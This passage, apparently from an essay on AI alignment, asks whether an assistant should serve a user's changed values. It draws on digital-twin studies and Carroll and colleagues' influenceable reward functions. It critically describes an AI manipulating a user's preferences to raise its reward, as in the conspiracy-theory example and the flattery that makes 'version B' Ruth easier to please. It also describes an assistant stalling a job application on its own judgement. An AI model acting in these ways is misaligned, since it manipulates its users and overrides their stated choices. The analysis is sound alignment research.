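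Christman's test concerns how Ruth *would* react, so a reliable prediction of her reaction would be good evidence about whether the value is hers, even if she never reflected on it. But a prediction that she would disown her independence doesn't amount to her disowning it, just as an accurate poll may show who would win an election but doesn't put anyone in office.

How accurate the forecast would be is an empirical question. Researchers call a language model set up to answer as a particular person a digital twin. The most encouraging results come from J. S. Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Personalities* that the interview-based twins scored 0.83 on questions from a large social survey, while twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74. To calculate these scores,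 Park's team divided each twin's accuracy by how accurately the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80 of 100 answers and their twin matches 68, the twin scores 0.85. On economic games, the twins scored 0.66.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, then compared their responses on 164 outcomes with those of their digital twins. An exact match scores 1. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation between people's and twins' responses shows how well the twins captured differences between people on the same question.

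| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Her answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks because random answers also score well. Adding hundreds of answers about personality, thinking and economic choices raised the model's accuracy by 0.002 over what it achieved with age, income, religion and similar details, a difference that could easily be chance. The added answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of about 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

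Later work has produced better results, but on easier tests. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 members of a German household panel and tested them on 183 panel questions the models hadn't seen. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590. The questions came from the same survey as the information about each person, which probably helped. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports a gain from teaching a system which earlier answers are relevant to each new question. With the model gpt-5.4-nano, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

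Ruth's twin would probably rely on her chat transcripts, and the evidence for that kind of data is less encouraging. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and neither did supplying more of them. The models did best with people who scored near the middle of each trait and often misjudged those at the extremes. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so current ones may do better.

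Quante's dilemma also has a statistical form. A twin that relies on demographic facts predicts what women of Ruth's age and background tend to feel about their families, and leaves out her biography. A twin built from the year's conversations draws mostly on the complaints that the assistant encouraged, so it may reproduce the influence under examination. Peng and colleagues also found that twins tend to be more rational than the people they represent. A company trying to simulate informed Ruth might therefore get something closer to fully rational Ruth, and in version B the two disagree.

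All of these researchers compared twins with answers that people gave to surveys, questionnaires and experimental tasks. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that Park's study didn't ask people who knew the participants well to judge the twins, or follow the twins over time. A high score on survey questions is little evidence that a twin can predict whether Ruth would still feel alienated from a value after weeks of thinking about its history.

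Researchers could test such predictions by having a system forecast how each volunteer would react to the history of one of her values, sealing the forecast so that it couldn't influence her, and then helping her go through the history over several weeks. If the forecasts usually matched what the volunteers came to feel, a forecast about Ruth would deserve some weight. It would be most useful as a reason for her to look at the history herself, particularly if the forecast was that she would dislike what she found.

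## Whether an AI should serve the changed value

Suppose Ruth's assistant also manages her email and calendar. At the start of the year she told it to keep Sundays free for her parents. She now wants Sundays for her own plans and has told it to turn down family invitations. Her mother writes to ask whether Ruth will come to lunch every Sunday this spring. The assistant could decline, as Ruth now wishes, or accept, as she once wished. It could apply Christman's test and decline only if her new value passes. Or it could neither accept nor decline until it is clearer how to judge the change.

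Ordinarily a new instruction replaces an old one, and a human secretary would simply follow it. But an AI may have spent a year changing the values behind the new instruction, which few secretaries have done. If developers train a system to satisfy people whose values it can change, the system may do best by making those people easier to satisfy.

### The earlier Ruth and the later Ruth

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI researchers usually represent what a person wants by one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the AI might do. In this model, the score R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′) also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI takes action a in situation s, which leads to situation s′. The action can also change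 θ, so she may score the same action differently afterwards. A case is normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by the standards of every state of mind she could come to have. Somebody then has to choose which state of mind's standards the AI should use.

Their simplest example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is 0 after two exposures and 100 after three. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he originally wanted it never to show him such material, even if he later became a believer.

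Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give an AI in such cases. They conclude that each one either risks bad influence or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful.

| Whose evaluation the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to change her into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections don't count at all |
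| The person's at the beginning | The AI may hold her to preferences she has outgrown |
| The one she would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on how she would have developed anyway |
| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring all later effects | Some bad influence works at once, as clickbait does |
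| That of one version of her, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose the version |
| That of every version she could become, none of whom may do worse than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Developers come close to the second objective when they train chatbots on people's ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer that wins the rater over by flattery can therefore score well, which is one way to understand the sycophancy in version B. The endorsement constraint in *Constructive Alignment* has a similar weakness because it judges a period of use by the person's final preferences.

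An assistant that serves the earlier value gains nothing by changing it, but it can still harm the person, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and score it at −10 at every step. An assistant that serves only his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

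Serving the earlier Ruth would have odd results too. The assistant could accept all her mother's invitations, but the earlier Ruth valued being close to her family, and she wouldn't be close to them if she spent lunch wishing she were elsewhere. To give the earlier Ruth what she wanted, the assistant would have to make the present Ruth enjoy Sundays again. Carroll and colleagues find the same incentive in Bob's case. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest, an AI that serves his initial preferences will try to convert him back.

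Regular updates wouldn't solve this. The developer could ask Ruth every January what she values and have the assistant serve her answer for the next twelve months. But if the assistant had changed one of her values during the previous year, she would report the changed value, and the developer would have the assistant serve that for the next year.

### Serving only some changes

Carroll and colleagues notice that people judge Bob's case differently if the story changes but the scores stay the same. Suppose an AI gives piano lessons to a boy who scores the first lesson at −100, then comes to love the piano and scores every later one at +100. Most people would be much less worried about him than about Bob. The scores don't capture whatever explains this difference, so a designer who wants an AI to serve some changed values and not others needs other information. Christman's test could provide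 it, because the test considers how the person came to hold the value.

Nora Ammann proposes another in a series of posts called *The Value Change Problem*. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, makes the same demand. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new value is good. Ammann's main criterion is how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A man who suspects he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it has changed legitimately. The change would be illegitimate if a cult had used drugs and coercive persuasion to give him the same love of jazz. Ammann finds it harder to classify someone who becomes obsessed with jazz as it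 fills his video recommendations.

Ruth in version B is in a similar position to the man with the videos. She could have closed the app at any time, but she couldn't correct for flattery she didn't know about. Ammann asks how much control Ruth had during the year, while Christman asks how she would react to learning about the flattery now. The answers can differ, as they might for the piano pupil who hated his lessons but loves to play. Ammann calls her account preliminary and expects cases from parenting and education to test it.

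Her second demand counts against always serving the earlier value. If the assistant showed Ruth only jobs within an hour of her parents' house because she once valued being near them, she might never discover that she wanted anything else. The assistant would have made it harder for her to change her mind, even though nobody had manipulated her.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* why better information may not settle which value to serve. If Ruth visits her parents less because she learns that they would like more time to themselves, her later preference is better informed, and the assistant has a good reason to follow it. But values also change through drift, deliberate choice or a new way of life, and then the later preference is no more informed or rational than the earlier one. Averaging the preferences of a person's past, present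 and future selves would require a weight for each self, and would ignore that the person has a single life to lead.

Christman's test can apply in these cases because it doesn't need one value to be more correct than the other. But it would be risky to make passing the test an AI's goal. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to serve only those changes that users would accept after learning how the changes came about. The assistant could score well by influencing people honestly, or by teaching them not to care where their values come from. The more the developer relied on the test, the more the assistant would gain by shaping how users reflect as well as what they value, and this shaping makes their acceptance poor evidence.

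### Telling a change from a fluctuation

We need to know that someone's values have changed before we can decide whether the change is legitimate. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how stable people's moral judgements are over a few days. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The researchers planned five sessions, up to three days apart, and analysed responses from the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

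On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to see whether the person weighed the patients' features the same way each time. The models for two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12.

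Of the 404 people, 147 were relatively stable in both their repeated answers and their fitted models, 153 were relatively unstable in both, and the rest were stable in only one. This affected how well an AI could learn what people wanted. Neural networks trained separately on each person's answers had error rates as much as 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, networks trained on one session also generally got worse at predicting later answers as time passed.

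Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier judgement, the later one or neither. In their data, the most stable people based their choices on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired and taking short cuts, an AI should probably follow their earlier choices. If they were working out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. The choices look the same in both cases, so it is hard to say which to follow. Some existing methods give more weight to a person's latest choices and others filter out inconsistency as noise, but each suits only one kind of change. The researchers therefore want systems to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

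No AI was trying to persuade these participants, and a layperson's choice between invented patients is very different from a value that organises her life. Still, the study suggests that if Ruth tells the assistant one evening that she's finished with Sunday lunches, it shouldn't rewrite her calendar for the year. But she has said so in different moods over several months, so fluctuation is a poor explanation, though the new value may still not be her own.

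### Acting before the matter is clear

The last objective in the table serves neither value at the other's expense. The AI may act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by her own standards, as she would be without it. In Ruth's case, the assistant could thank her mother for the invitation and say that Ruth will reply by Wednesday, which neither the earlier nor the later Ruth would mind. But somebody has to answer on Wednesday, and no answer suits both of them.

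Waiting can also favour one side, because it is neutral only while all the options remain open. Suppose the application for the job abroad is due on Friday, and the assistant holds it back because it isn't sure that the value Ruth now places on independence is really her own. Once the deadline passes, the assistant has served her earlier value, whatever its developer intended.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers should aim for what a good assistant would do instead of targeting a person's preferences. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. If a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets their values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also considers other people, so it wouldn't send a cruel reply to Ruth's mother just because Ruth was angry that morning.

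On this approach, the assistant would remind Ruth that she used to keep Sundays for her parents and ask whether she wants to decline Sunday lunches for the whole spring. If she says yes, it declines them. The assistant still has to avoid manipulating her, so its developer needs some account of which influences are acceptable. But the developer can apply that account to the assistant's behavior, for example by forbidding automatic agreement, without deciding which of Ruth's values are authentic.

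### A hundred people with one assistant

The question is harder when a shared decision depends on many people's values than when one person can answer it for herself. Suppose 100 people share an assistant and have agreed that the majority will decide whether it stores their conversations. At the start, 55 of them put privacy before convenience and 45 put convenience first. After a year of using the assistant, 20 of the 55 have switched to convenience, and nobody has switched the other way. The table shows the count for each way of treating those 20 people.

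| Treatment of the 20 who switched | Privacy first | Convenience first |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every change | 55 | 45 |
| Count every change | 35 | 65 |
| 16 disown the change after reflection, and their earlier value counts again | 51 | 49 |
| 16 disown the change after reflection, and neither of their values counts | 35 | 49 |
| The assistant guides the reflection, only 3 disown the change, and their earlier value counts again | 38 | 62 |

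Privacy wins in the third row and loses in the last, although the people, the year and the assistant are the same. Thirteen people react differently because of who helped them reflect. The third-row result is also very close, and would have been a tie if 15 people had disowned the change instead of 16.

The 16 people in the fourth row are easy to overlook. Someone who disowns her new value doesn't automatically get her old one back. She may be unsure, or care less about the question. If the group leaves these 16 out of the count, convenience wins by 49 to 35 even though the test went against the assistant. The group should therefore ask them what they value now. Before it learns which rule would help which side, it should also decide how to count anyone who doesn't know.

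The group could keep a narrow majority from deciding everything by weighting each value by the number of people who hold it. With £100,000 to spend on new features, it would give privacy £35,000 if every change counts, £51,000 after the independent reflection and £38,000 after the guided one. But any agreement that gives weight to people's values also gives someone a reason to change those values before the count. Here, the company would shift £1,000 of the spending for each person it converted, even if it never won a majority.

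Using the values people held at the start would remove that reason, at least for changes after that date. But it would also override the new values of the four people who would stand by them after independent reflection. The earlier values have histories too, and some of the 45 may have stopped caring about privacy because of an app they used years ago. By testing only the 20 who switched, the group treats everyone else's values as authentic without checking them.

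Twenty people switched from privacy to convenience and none switched the other way, which suggests a common cause. If people were just giving unsteady answers, some should have moved in each direction. With 10% switching at random, about five or six people would leave privacy and four or five would leave convenience, so the totals would hardly change. The assistant is an obvious candidate, but people might instead have been responding to news that a privacy law had made stored conversations much safer. A similar group without the assistant would help to separate these explanations. If only four of that group's 55 privacy supporters switched, the assistant probably caused most of the difference. That still wouldn't show which people it had changed, or whether it had changed them with good arguments.

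The assistant shouldn't run the test, and neither should its maker if the company profits from stored conversations. Someone independent could prepare the history and let the company and its critics correct factual errors. The 20 people could then reflect with different helpers or with none, and speak for themselves. Independence doesn't guarantee fairness, since an alarming account of the year could make people disown a change they had good reasons for. The gap between 16 and 3 shows that guidance mattered, but it doesn't show which group got the better guidance. One could find out by giving each group the other group's account and asking them again.

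The group may not need a single answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the assumption that AI should satisfy everyone's preferences added together. They treat the preferences people report as information about what matters, and consider rules that give more weight, or even a veto, to the people with the most at stake. They also favour many AI systems that follow different agreed standards. In this group, each person could choose whether the assistant stores her own conversations. The group would need to vote only on choices that can't be made separately, such as whether the assistant records meetings they all attend.

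### Speaking for a value one may be wrong about

Christman rejects using a model to predict how the 20 people would react, instead of having them reflect, and then restoring the earlier value of everyone predicted to disown the new one. His reason is a distinction between epistemic and personal authority. A person has epistemic authority over her values if there is already a settled truth about them and she is in the best position to know it. She has personal authority if she is the one who gets to express them, even if she lacks epistemic authority.

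An AI that estimates Ruth's reward function and then maximises it treats her instructions as evidence about that function, so it has a reason to overrule her if the rest of the evidence points the other way. This is close to the Hobbesian view of government, which Christman rejects. "We are not merely counting votes," he writes. He prefers the view that people partly settle what they stand for by giving reasons to one another and listening to the replies.

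Christman is discussing citizens and the state, and running someone's calendar is a much smaller matter. But if even an elected government may not replace a person's stated values with its own estimate of them, it is hard to see why a company's software should be allowed to. The assistant can tell Ruth that she may regret declining, but its prediction that a better-informed Ruth would want to go doesn't entitle it to accept the invitation in her name.

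A person has personal authority only if she is sincere and reasonably consistent, although she can be torn or change her mind when she learns something new. If Ruth told the assistant every morning to accept her mother's invitations and every evening to refuse them, and denied that these instructions conflicted, the assistant would have good reason to ask her before sending anything.

The distinction gives a less comfortable result in the group. In the guided exercise, 17 people reflected and said that convenience was their own value. They seem to have the authority to say so, even though the assistant that changed them also helped them reflect. If the group ignores their answers, it claims to know their values better than they do, but if it accepts them without question, it lets the assistant gain 17 votes by influencing people twice. The group can instead tell them how the assistant guided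 the exercise and ask them again, which respects their authority while still treating the exercise as doubtful. Their new answers should count unless someone can show that the second exercise was distorted too.

### Presuming that a change is real

Quante's proposal to presume that people are autonomous fits this situation well. Under this presumption, the assistant follows Ruth's changed value by default, and whoever objects bears the burden of proof.

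The objection has to identify a specific problem with how Ruth's value formed. Her use of an AI and her mother's dislike of the result aren't enough, since both are also true in version A, where she weighed sound arguments. In version B, an objector could point to the automatic agreement that Ruth took for independent advice. In version C, the developer's plan would justify investigating, but if the assistant used only sound arguments, the plan alone wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong with her value.

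A successful objection should lead to more reflection before anyone sets the value aside. Ruth would learn how the value formed and have time to consider it. Meanwhile, the assistant might delay any action she couldn't undo, unless the delay would make her miss the opportunity. If she then confirmed the value, the assistant would serve it. A critic shouldn't be able to reopen the matter every month with the same evidence, because the presumption would then give her very little protection.

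The presumption is less reliable when influence is hard to detect. Ruth can't object to flattery she never noticed, her mother hasn't seen the conversations, and the company has little reason to look. A lack of objections might mean only that nobody was in a position to object. Observed regret is equally incomplete evidence, since most users never learn enough to regret anything. So the presumption needs some outside monitoring, such as regular checks on how often an assistant agrees with unfair complaints and whether its users' values all move in the same direction.

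How strong an objection has to be depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that Ruth's new value isn't her own, S the harm of refusing to serve a value that is hers, and M the harm of serving one that isn't. Refusing does less expected harm than serving only if pM is greater than (1 − p)S, which means that

p > S / (S + M).

If wrongly refusing is three times as bad as wrongly serving, the assistant should refuse only when p is above 75%, and if the reverse is true, the threshold falls to 25%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and p is about as hard to estimate, but the formula shows why the stakes should affect the decision. Declining a lunch is easy to undo, so the assistant should just do it. It would have more reason to make sure that Ruth had seen the history before helping her sell her flat.

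For decisions about Ruth's own life, Christman's view makes S large. If the assistant refuses to act on a value she sincerely holds, it treats her as unable to speak for herself, and this wrongs her even if the value came from flattery. Refusals would also mostly affect people whose values had changed a great deal, including those who had left a strict religion or a bad marriage with an AI's help. Their families might be quick to say an AI had talked them into it.

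M is larger than it looks from Ruth's case, because serving a manipulated value can reward the manipulator. If a company earns more from users who have drifted away from their families, and its assistant serves their changed values without question, the company has a reason to cause more drift. In the group, the mistake also harms the people who never changed. The 35 who still put privacy first would lose control of their data because the assistant had influenced other people.

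But taking away the company's reward doesn't require ignoring what Ruth now wants. The assistant can decline the Sunday lunches as she asks, while the developer gives it no credit in training for her now being easier to please. Carroll and colleagues' results suggest that no simple formula will achieve this, but developers can at least score an assistant on its conduct, including whether it raised considerations on both sides, as well as on the user's satisfaction afterwards. Elections work roughly this way. Many countries punish people who bribe voters and limit campaign spending, but they don't discount a citizen's vote because a misleading advertisement won her over. The group could likewise count what its members say after they have seen the history, and still forbid the company to profit from stored conversations if an independent check found that the company's assistant had misled them.
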